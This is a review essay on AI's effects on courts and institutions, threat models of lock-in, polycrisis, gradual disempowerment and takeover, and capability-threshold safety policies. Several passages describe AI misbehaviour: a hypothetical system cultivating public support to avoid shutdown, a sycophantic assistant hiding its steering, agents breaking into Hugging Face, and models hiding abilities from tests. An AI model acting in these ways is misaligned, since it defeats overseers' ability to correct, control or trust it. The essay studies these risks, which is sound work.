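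Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that the argument seems to compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, according to his summary in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* Real universities and courts are often slow, expensive and closed to outsiders, and AI might improve some of this. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the exchange in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, notes that Perlman's school is enthusiastic about AI and that Claude helped to draft Perlman's reply. Horwitz partly agrees with both sides. He thinks AI is speeding up a decline that had already begun, since trust in institutions was falling long before chatbots existed.

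### More people without lawyers

American federal courts are a good place to test these arguments because they keep detailed records, can't simply turn cases away, and can't get more permanent judges unless Congress approves them. For about two decades, roughly 11% of civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, involved people without lawyers. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that this share reached 16.8% in the year to September 2025.

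*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise among plaintiffs. From the years before ChatGPT's release to the years after, the average number of cases filed by people without lawyers rose by 55%, while the number filed by lawyers fell by 3%. The total rose by only about 3%, so the change has been more in who files lawsuits than in how many are filed.

AI is probably responsible for some of the rise. Shah and Levy found the rise mostly in cases such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened, and hardly at all in patent or securities cases. They also ran a commercial AI detector, Pangram, on 200 complaints from each year, and it found AI-generated text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compares ordinary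 cases with petitions from prisoners, who presumably have much less access to chatbots, in the same 89 court districts. By 2025 self-representation had risen by 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases, or 5.7 after adjusting for earlier trends. Its three authors work for an AI company, though the court data come from public records.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that other causes could explain the rise. Household debt has grown, and people who can't pay their debts can't afford lawyers. In 2025 federal agencies also cut back on enforcing consumer and civil rights law, which left more people to sue for themselves. The comparison with prisoners doesn't settle this, because neither change would affect prisoners much. The response also calls AI detectors unreliable and notes that Pangram's published benchmark did not include legal text.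 This objection is weaker, because Shah and Levy ran the detector on 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and it flagged only one.

### What the extra cases do to the courts

Courts have more to read. Shah and Levy counted the entries on each case's docket, the official list of filings, orders and hearings, during its first 180 days. By spring 2025, cases involving people without lawyers were producing 158% more entries per court than before ChatGPT. Part of the increase came from a rise in entries per case, from 16.9 to 23.3. Cases in which both sides had lawyers also rose, from 18.2 entries to 22.5, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

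However, cases don't take longer, and they end in much the same ways. Judges dismissed about 60% of resolved cases involving people without lawyers before ChatGPT and 63% afterwards, while the share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%. The federal courts therefore show strain but not the breakdown that Hartzog and Silbey predict. Judges may be coping by spending less time on each document, which would not show up in these figures.

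Some judges are losing patience with court filings written with AI. *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports a warning to litigants from Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's appeal court. *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) describes three Florida judges who criticised a lawyer for "frivolous, scattershot arguments" written with AI. Keeping out people without lawyers would therefore not solve the problem.

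State courts, which hear most American civil cases, may be under more pressure. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, in two California counties.

### Does cheaper access help the people who were shut out?

AI seems to bring newcomers into court. Cohen-Sasson used features of the writing to flag complaints that AI had probably helped to draft. About 79% of these came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of other complaints. But the newcomers are not mainly the poorest. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers who had their court fees waived fell from 42% to 36%.

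The flagged complaints cited more law, but judges dismissed 61% of them, compared with 54% of the others, and the plaintiffs were no more likely to win. Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that it was still "very, very, very rare" for people without lawyers to win. People whose cases are too weak to interest a lawyer may be especially likely to ask a chatbot for help, so the higher dismissal rate doesn't show that AI made their complaints worse.

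Few people without lawyers win a judgment, but more of them now settle. Shah and Levy found that settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. The records don't show what the settlements were worth, but some of these people probably got something they would not otherwise have had. For many people, the alternative to AI is no help at all. The Decoder reports that up to half of low-income tenants facing eviction in New York still come to court without a lawyer, despite a law that guarantees them one.

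The evidence on access therefore favours Perlman over Hartzog and Silbey, although the benefits are smaller than the rise in filings suggests. The burden falls partly on other people waiting for the same judges. The Decoder also describes a possible "arms race" in which each side uses AI to file more and every case takes up more of the court's time.

### Beyond the courts

The evidence on other institutions is thinner. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that British public bodies are struggling with complaints written with AI, a problem it calls "AI clog". In peer review, where researchers judge each other's papers before publication, Pangram classed 21% of about 75,000 reviews for a leading AI conference as entirely AI-generated, the journal Nature reported in November 2025. This documents a change in how reviewers work, but it doesn't show whether the conference accepted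 worse papers.

The New Hampshire calls were a documented attempt to keep people from voting, but nobody has shown that they kept many at home, and Biden won the primary easily. The claim that AI will make voters' errors more alike is still a prediction. Research on schools has mostly measured what students learn, as in the Turkish experiment with mathematics, rather than how AI changes schools themselves.

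### Can institutions adapt?

Institutions have adapted to new technology before. Newspapers survived the switch from typesetting machines to computers, and Horwitz thinks institutions often benefit from such changes, though he adds that a typesetters' strike against the new machines helped put four New York newspapers out of business. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that institutions adjusted to the printing press and the internet, but argue that they have years, rather than decades, to adjust to AI.

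How well an institution copes with AI seems to depend on what it is free to change. Shah and Levy describe how the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld received five times its usual number of submissions in February 2023, many of them written by AI. The magazine stopped accepting stories for a while, which a court can't do. An agency could redesign its consultations within months, but a court system that needs more judges has to wait for legislators.

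AI can also help officials sort and answer what they receive. More capable models should make fewer sorting errors, so progress in AI could help officials handle the floods of submissions that cheap AI causes. But senders can start immediately with a free chatbot and need no one's permission, while an agency has to buy a system, test it and be ready to explain to a judge why it grouped one person's comment with 8,000 others.

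## How influence could become catastrophic or lead to displacement

An existential catastrophe is a loss that nobody can ever undo. A town whose planning office can't answer its letters has a serious problem, but it can hire staff or change the rules. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that showing AI could badly disrupt a society does not show that the society could never recover, so the two claims need separate evidence. They add that recovery needn't bring back the same institutions. If newspapers disappeared and people found another reliable way to learn the news, they would have recovered. Influence therefore becomes catastrophic only if something permanently stops people from regaining their judgement or rebuilding the institutions that depend on it.

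### How a belief could become locked in

AI influence could sustain itself. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who all consult the same AI about a question with a correct answer. Each person keeps gathering imperfect but unbiased evidence. The AI learns their beliefs, combines them, and reports the result back. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, and the loop repeats.

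The outcome depends on the strength of the loop, *L*. For *n* users,

*L* = *n* × *a* × *b*

where *a* is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and *b* is the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If *L* is 0.9, the echo of an early mistake shrinks by a tenth each time it goes round the loop, and after 50 rounds only about 0.5% of it is left. If *L* is 1.1, the echo grows by a tenth each round and is about 117 times as strong after 50. New evidence arrives at a steady rate and can't keep up. Qiu and colleagues prove that when *L* is above 1 the group never settles on the right answer, however much evidence its members collect. With 100 users, weights just over 0.1 are enough.

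The proof shows that the group will be wrong, but it doesn't show how large the error will be. Its members might become certain that a town has 10,100 residents when it has 10,000. The low threshold also depends on the AI adding up its users' opinions as if each contained new evidence. If it averaged them instead, giving each of the 100 users a weight of 0.01, *L* would equal *b*, and lock-in would occur only if users trusted the AI more than themselves.

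Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process, using a small language model to play both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The four topics came from r/ChangeMyView and included whether a shrinking population would be good for young people. On all four, the group ended up near one extreme. But the simulated people followed instructions about how far to trust the authority and never saw new evidence, so they had little chance to correct a mistake.

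The team examined about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 real users had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. The variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the team's main measure, the trend turned downwards each time the site switched to a newer version of a model, which could happen if models trained on people's opinions were feeding those opinions back to them. Among the heaviest 1% of users, all six measures of variety fell with the updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

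The researchers call this early-stage evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. People may also send a chatbot a narrower range of messages once they learn what it is good for, even if their own ideas remain as varied as before.

An assistant could also lock in one person's past preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap", in which a user trusts an assistant because it knows them well, so they rely on it more, and it keeps steering them towards what they used to want. The user can overrule the assistant, but only if they notice they need to, and a sycophantic assistant can hide the signs.

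Some beliefs have lasted for many centuries without any help from AI. Qiu and colleagues give the examples of geocentrism (the belief that the sun goes round the earth) and the acceptance of slavery. But some people kept checking the evidence or objecting, and most societies eventually gave up both beliefs. Permanent lock-in would require winning over or silencing such people in every country. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking works against lock-in, as does AI that learns from sources other than human opinion, and they leave open whether these would be enough to prevent it.

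### Small harms and a large shock

Kasirzadeh describes how AI could cause a catastrophe gradually, without any belief having to last forever. On this accumulative view of existential risk, many ordinary AI systems each damage one part of society. The damage spreads to other parts and adds up until society can no longer correct itself. Eventually it collapses after a shock it would once have survived. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where emissions that are each minor add up to a large total. On the decisive view, by contrast, one superintelligent system causes the catastrophe, and no opposing force is strong enough to stop it. For instance, the computing power that the paperclip machine seizes makes it better at seizing more.

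Her 2040 scenario ends with a cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that automated manipulation has already made unstable, and riots follow. Years of forged news have left people so distrustful and divided that attempts to restore order fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

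Influence helps explain why people in this story fail to recover from the blackout, though it doesn't cause the blackout. The damage it does also attracts little attention, whereas a takeover is much easier to imagine and warn people about. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that harms that build up through daily use are hard to assess because no single event clearly breaks a rule.

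### Harms that make one another worse

A polycrisis is a set of crises that aggravate one another. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) assumes a world much like today's, in which no single government or company dominates, people can keep up with the pace of change if AI helps them, and no AI resembles the paperclip machine. Bales claims that AI will cause several different harms in this world, including cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and greater inequality. Bales also claims that these harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than they would separately, and that the total will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe, or to be one.

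Most of the argument depends on how the harms interact. Bales thinks some of them would weaken society's ability to deal with the others. Inequality can create a group of ambitious people who can't join the elite and try to overthrow it, with support from others who have fallen behind. Constant emergencies use up staff and money, as Covid did in Britain's hospitals. Rich people can protect themselves from many harms, for example by paying for a private hospital when an accident shuts the public one. The people with the most power therefore have the least reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

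A simple formula shows why interaction matters so much. Suppose a harm weakens society enough to cause further harm *r* times as large, which causes more in the same proportion, and so on. Then

*total harm* = *first harm* / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, the total harm is twice the first harm, and if *r* is 0.9, it is ten times the first harm. If *r* is 1 or more, the harm grows until something changes *r*. A modest difference in how well a society repairs itself could therefore determine whether it has a bad decade or collapses.

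Bales describes three ways this could become permanent. Power could end up with a few people or states, who use surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep it. Control could pass to AI systems that compete on behalf of narrow interests, or that pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as economic output, in ways that harm human wellbeing. Finally, AI could take over a society too weak to resist.

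Influence is only one part of this model, and the documented harms are far from catastrophic. The WannaCry attack on Britain's health service, Bales's example of a damaging cyberattack, cost £92 million. He accepts that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on elections so far. The model depends on AI making such harms much larger and more frequent, and on those harms happening close enough together to interact.

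### A culture that no longer needs people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that needs no shock. It works through culture, which they define as beliefs, values and practices as well as art and media. They treat ideas and customs as competing to spread, much as organisms do. Some spread because they help people, like a good recipe or a way of settling quarrels. Others exploit people's weaknesses, but the damage has always been limited because ideas needed people to carry them, so a movement that persuaded all its followers to starve would die out with them.

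AI could remove this limit if it wrote, chose and passed on much of what people read and watch. An idea could then spread because machines reproduce it easily, even if it harmed the people who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of instructions could then make other companies' models behave similarly. Sydney did little harm, and it spread mainly because people found it fascinating. The example therefore shows that machines can help preserve a piece of culture, but it isn't evidence that culture can survive without people.

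Culture could also change too fast for people to adapt. Society took years to learn to be wary of spam and addictive feeds, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce subtler dangers more quickly. They expect human culture to survive at first, and compare its possible future to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose communities have little power over the countries they live in.

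*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that gradual disempowerment starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and changed election results. The experiments on real feeds found small effects or none, so they don't support this claim. The causal argument could still be right, but it lacks the proof the paper claims.

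### How the economy, the state and culture affect one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, the state and culture can do harm as well as provide the checks people usually expect from them. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. An AI company that grew rich by replacing workers could shape law and attitudes in the same way, and those changes would help it replace more workers.

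Using one system to protect another can also move the problem instead of solving it. If a state protected its citizens from harmful AI-made culture, it would gain power over what they read and hear. If citizens got more power over the state to prevent this abuse, the state would be more exposed to AI's influence on their opinions. Kulveit made a similar complaint about redistribution.

Influence can lead to displacement without anyone deciding to replace people. Sharma and colleagues consider teams of people and AI whose work no longer reflects the people's own values. If these teams are faster or cheaper than people working alone, competition will favour them, and a growing share of important work will reflect values that nobody on the team holds. Everyone might still have a job but have lost much of their influence over what it produces.

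Displacement can increase influence in turn. When AI replaces journalists, teachers or songwriters, fewer people make the culture that others grow up with. Officials who rely on AI to write and interpret the law have less practice questioning the AI's advice. A state that no longer needs its citizens' work has less to lose by misleading them.

### Influence as a route to takeover

Bales argues that takeover is more plausible in a society already in crisis. If people have handed over much of their power, an AI system needs less capability to take the rest. A weaker desire for power would also be enough to motivate an attempt, because trying is less risky. People who can't agree on the facts will be slower to recognise the danger and act together against it.

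Carlsmith's figures suggest how large this effect could be. He estimated that if power-seeking AI did a trillion dollars of damage, there was a 40% chance it would go on to disempower nearly everyone. If a weakened society raised this to 60%, his overall estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.7%. Earlier crises might also make people more careful. If that lowered the 40% to 30%, the overall estimate would fall to 3.9%. Bales accepts that this could happen but thinks the weakening of society would outweigh it, because a society in a polycrisis has lost much of its ability to act on a warning.

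An AI could also use influence on its own behalf. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a speculative online essay, describes a hypothetical system that understands people very well but can't seize power. It can run only in a large data centre, and people would shut it down if it tried anything openly hostile. So it builds public support over a long period, until switching it off would be unpopular and many people want to relax the limits on what it may do, which lets it gain freedom without breaking the rules.

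The essay treats this scenario as very uncertain. The scenario requires AI to stay at a middling level of capability for a long time. It also assumes that one system is far ahead of the rest, since rivals could expose or oppose it. The persuasion experiments give mixed support. AI can out-argue experts, but most of the effect fades within months, and the AI would have to keep its supporters for years. Covert persuasion in everyday conversations barely worked.

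Long relationships with people might help an AI influence them. Jedlička cites a study in which young children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. He expects some people to become attached to AI companions and others to depend on AI companies for their living, and thinks these people could form a bloc that defends AI. This could happen without an AI planning it. He also expects an opposing movement among people who have lost work or feel that AI limits their freedom, so an AI with devoted supporters might also face strong opposition.

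A reader of the essay pointed out, and its author agreed, that a company could run the same campaign deliberately. Suppose a chatbot persuades a million people to oppose a safety law. If its developer arranged this to save money, it is a case of influence. If the AI did it to avoid being shut down, it is also a step towards takeover. The conversations might be identical, so reading them wouldn't show which had happened. The damage to public judgement and the effect on the law would be the same in both cases.

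### Would society recover?

The obvious objection to all these arguments is that societies have survived plagues, wars and the collapse of empires. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as Covid did. But civilisation recovered from Covid, even though it disrupted nearly every country at once amid a great deal of misinformation. Close connections can also help countries recover, since a country whose factories have stopped can buy from one whose factories still run. The past is still an imperfect guide, because the earlier crises didn't involve machines that could take over people's roles while societies recovered.

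Harms may also offset one another. Bales gives the example of a dramatic AI accident that leads to strict regulation that prevents other harms. AI might also strengthen computer security more than it helps hackers, or make governments better at their jobs. Bales largely sets these possibilities aside because he wants to understand how things could go badly wrong. This is a reasonable way to study a danger, and he compares it to NASA studying how a space mission might fail. But although the model helps explain how a catastrophe might happen, it can't be used to estimate how likely one is.

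Jedlička, who thinks these scenarios underestimate resistance, adds that different parts of the world will probably adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. Europe has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese state has tighter control over how companies deploy AI. A collapse of public judgement in one country might therefore serve as a warning to the others. This is a good reason to doubt Kulveit and colleagues' claim that a loss of influence would be global. They answer that countries which protected human influence by using less AI could fall behind, leaving the most powerful economies in countries that hadn't protected it.

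Jedlička doesn't think past recoveries guarantee future ones. He warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only by the cases that people lived through. He also thinks that if a government defeated a revolt against AI, it could delay change for decades or set a society's course permanently.

Nobody has measured how close any society is to a point of no return. Kasirzadeh leaves the critical threshold for later work, and Kulveit and colleagues list it among their open questions. Nobody knows, for example, whether *r* in the formula for interacting harms is 0.2 or 0.95. Critics say the accumulative view is too complex to be useful. Kasirzadeh answers that society is complex, and that monitoring could find early signs of trouble that a simple scenario like the paperclip maximiser would miss. This is a fair defence of studying the risk, but until somebody knows which signs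 come before a collapse, nobody can tell whether a rise in polarisation or cybercrime is a warning or only temporary.

Kasirzadeh concludes that there is "no inherent reason" to find the accumulative view less plausible than the decisive one. Even if that is true, it doesn't make the two views equally likely. Bales claims only that his model is plausible enough to deserve more study, and the evidence supports that claim.

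### What would make the loss permanent

One way to separate the two concerns is to imagine that everyone regained sound judgement overnight. If people still held the important posts, they could sack bad advisers, repeal bad laws and switch off harmful systems. Repairing the damage might take years, but they could start immediately. If AI systems held those posts, or a few people with loyal AI systems did, sound judgement might not help. The table applies this test to the outcomes described above.

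| Outcome | What prevents recovery | What influence contributes | Could people recover if their judgement returned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false belief becomes locked in | People see no reason to change their minds | The whole mechanism | Yes |
| Society collapses after a shock | Ruined infrastructure, war | Distrust that blocks repair | Perhaps, if enough survives |
| A few people hold all the power | Surveillance and autonomous weapons | Confusion that stops others from resisting in time | Probably not |
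| AI gradually replaces people | AI runs the economy and the state | A culture that accepts the change | Only while they still have leverage |
| AI takes over | AI can defeat any resistance | Public support, or weak opposition | No |

Influence alone produces the catastrophe only in the first row, and the evidence that such a state could last forever is weak. In the other rows, something else makes the loss permanent, and influence makes people more likely to let it happen. The two concerns therefore involve different mechanisms, but they aren't independent risks. Adding the probability of catastrophe from influence to the probability of catastrophe from displacement would count many of the same futures twice.

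Influence from even quite weak AI systems can be dangerous, because they can spread distrust or encourage people to stop thinking for themselves. But gradual replacement and takeover can cause permanent loss only if AI is very capable. A small group would also need very capable AI to rule without anyone else's cooperation.

Collapse is the exception because, as Bales notes, a society less able to respond would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or a nuclear war, and neither requires advanced AI. If fake videos and flattering chatbots had led the public to ignore health officials, a new disease could kill many more people. Even then, most pandemics would leave enough people alive to rebuild, so an existential catastrophe by this route would probably also require a shock far worse than any in recorded history.

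## Policies tied to what AI can do

A takeover would require very capable AI, so people who fear one want to know how capable each new model is before it can do any harm. Under most of the rules they propose, a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities and compares the results with a threshold chosen in advance. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards, or stop work until it can add them.

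The threshold has to be well below the dangerous level, because safeguards take time to build and models improve in the meantime. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer for this reason. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives an example of normal progress in which a developer triples its computing power in a year and makes its methods three times as efficient, which is like having nine times the computing power. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months, or about five if progress were twice as fast. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024 because it couldn't predict how large one needed to be.

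### Anthropic's thresholds

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety policy for their most capable models in 2025. Most such efforts are voluntary. Anthropic's policy has four thresholds, and for each one the company describes what it thinks every leading developer should be able to show.

| Threshold | What the AI could do | What developers should show |
|---|---|---|
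| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make one | Small groups can't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need | Well-funded groups can't either |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | The AI won't do this |
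| Automated research | Replace a whole research staff, or dramatically speed up progress | Not even states or the company's own chief executive could misuse the model, and it has no dangerous goals |

The threshold for sabotage depends on how capable the system is, how heavily people rely on it, and how much access they give it.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to stop

Anthropic used to promise that it would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests were less clear than it had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were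 available by the time the trials finished. Some safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had described the highest standard of protection against theft by foreign states as "currently not possible".

The main reason was competition. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if two leading companies both race, 8% if only one does, and 2% if neither does. A company that stops alone loses customers and reduces the risk by only two percentage points, but if both stop, the risk falls by eight. Anthropic argues that stopping alone could even increase the risk, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. This may be true, but careless companies can make the same argument.

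Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that its most capable models are safe. The other is when all its close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither situation includes having a careless competitor close behind, which is when a race would be most dangerous. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

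*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if competitors didn't make similar commitments. If that is right, the old promise protected the public less than it seemed to.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic counts its threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles in speed and AI is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two, so a ninefold gain in a year would become an 81-fold gain.

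Anthropic can count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had seen from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this filing with two earlier versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had happened in the past.

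Counting forecasts makes sense because test results only measure finished models. But outsiders can't check this forecast, because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and its redactions kept METR from publishing the company's forecasts.

The observed figures were too close to 2 to tell whether the rule applied. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version that the factor was 1.97. The range around METR's own later estimate included values above and below 2. Nobody can yet measure AI progress precisely enough to apply a rule that takes effect at exactly 2.

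Under its policy, Anthropic will respond to meeting the threshold by keeping full records of its AI development and using AI to search them for threats, attempting ambitious security research, testing its models' behaviour, and publishing the results for outside review. The policy didn't oblige the company to stop, but *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

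### Triggers in law

A law needs a trigger that regulators can check. Capability is hard to measure, so legislators have mostly used training compute, which developers can count.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or a decision by the European Commission | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft | Duties apply since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
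| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies that have over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

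None of these laws requires a developer to stop when a model reaches a specific capability. California requires large developers to publish the capability thresholds they use, but lets them choose the thresholds. The European Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities or number of users, not only its compute.

Limits based on compute also become outdated. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below both limits. Bengio and colleagues add that AI's improvement increasingly comes from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* notes that a model could help someone design a biological weapon while being mediocre at everything else. Such a model might never come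 near either limit.

The American government has also directly restricted models because of what they can do, although *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. Companies can't easily prepare for such restrictions when officials apply them case by case.

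### Proposals to slow down or stop

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they wanted the ability to slow down later and weren't asking for a slowdown yet.

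In September, the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Thresholds are supposed to prompt action before an incident like this happens.

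Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- A significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use it to improve later models.
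- The government could block the training or use of models that posed an unacceptable risk.

The waiting period is meant to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimates its effect with a model of AI progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay these by about two and four weeks respectively if the policy stayed in place. It is also delaying one large training run by six weeks, but Lifland expects this to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue. These estimates are medians of very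 wide ranges, but they suggest that pausing training achieves little if research continues.

Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. He would also rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than wait for a model to reach a dangerous level, because people will always dispute whether a model is safe.

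Others want a halt regardless of what competitors do. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported building it. The call drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Such a ban still depends on what AI can do, so somebody would have to decide how close to superintelligence a company could get.

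Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that a pause might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that people would lose its benefits, and that companies can build it safely. The first objection is strong against a pause by one country, but much weaker against an agreement that all the leading countries could verify. Lifland disagrees mainly with the claim that companies can build it safely. If making AI safe takes many years of work, a 90-day wait won't be enough.

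### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests, for instance by making compliance too expensive for new competitors. Sacks had made the same charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of using fear to promote state laws that harmed start-ups. Amodei replied at the time that California's law, which Anthropic supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

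That exemption for small companies answers part of the charge, because it removes an advantage that large companies would otherwise have. Without it, testing that costs $20 million a year would barely affect a company with $20 billion in revenue but might force one with $30 million to close. Amodei also takes two positions that a company seeking protection would normally oppose. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that states should be free to pass stricter laws than any federal one, and that obeying the rules shouldn't protect AI companies from being sued.

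The waiting period could still help whichever company is ahead. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival. The lead stays at three months if both have to wait 90 days when they reach the same level of capability, but it disappears if only the first to get there has to wait. Legislators could therefore reduce the risk of capture through how they define a new frontier model.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Sacks's suspicion of Amodei but reaches the opposite conclusion. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and argues that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that Anthropic's core business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company tells investors it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. A limit on self-improvement would therefore hurt Anthropic's business,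 which makes Amodei's proposal more credible but also gives the company a strong reason to do little until a law binds everyone. If so, the risk of regulatory capture is a reason for legislators to write the rules themselves rather than have none.

### Who sets the threshold, and who checks it

Anthropic has changed its thresholds several times. In 2024 it decided that a model's ability to survive and copy itself should prompt more tests instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. In May 2025, the month it introduced stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It revised the threshold for automated research in March 2025, April 2026 and July 2026. Since the July revision, AI that only keeps progress from slowing down doesn't meet the threshold.

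Some changes to the policy are sensible, since nobody in 2023 could say exactly what dangers later models would pose. Anthropic explained its changes and published the differences between versions. But the company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and earns more money if it carries on. Its chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision under the policy. Anthropic itself thinks outside bodies should ideally judge whether developers have made a good enough case for safety.

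Even with better judges, the tests would still need to improve. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that hides an ability will seem to be below a threshold it has already passed, and this is most likely with the systems that could attempt a takeover.

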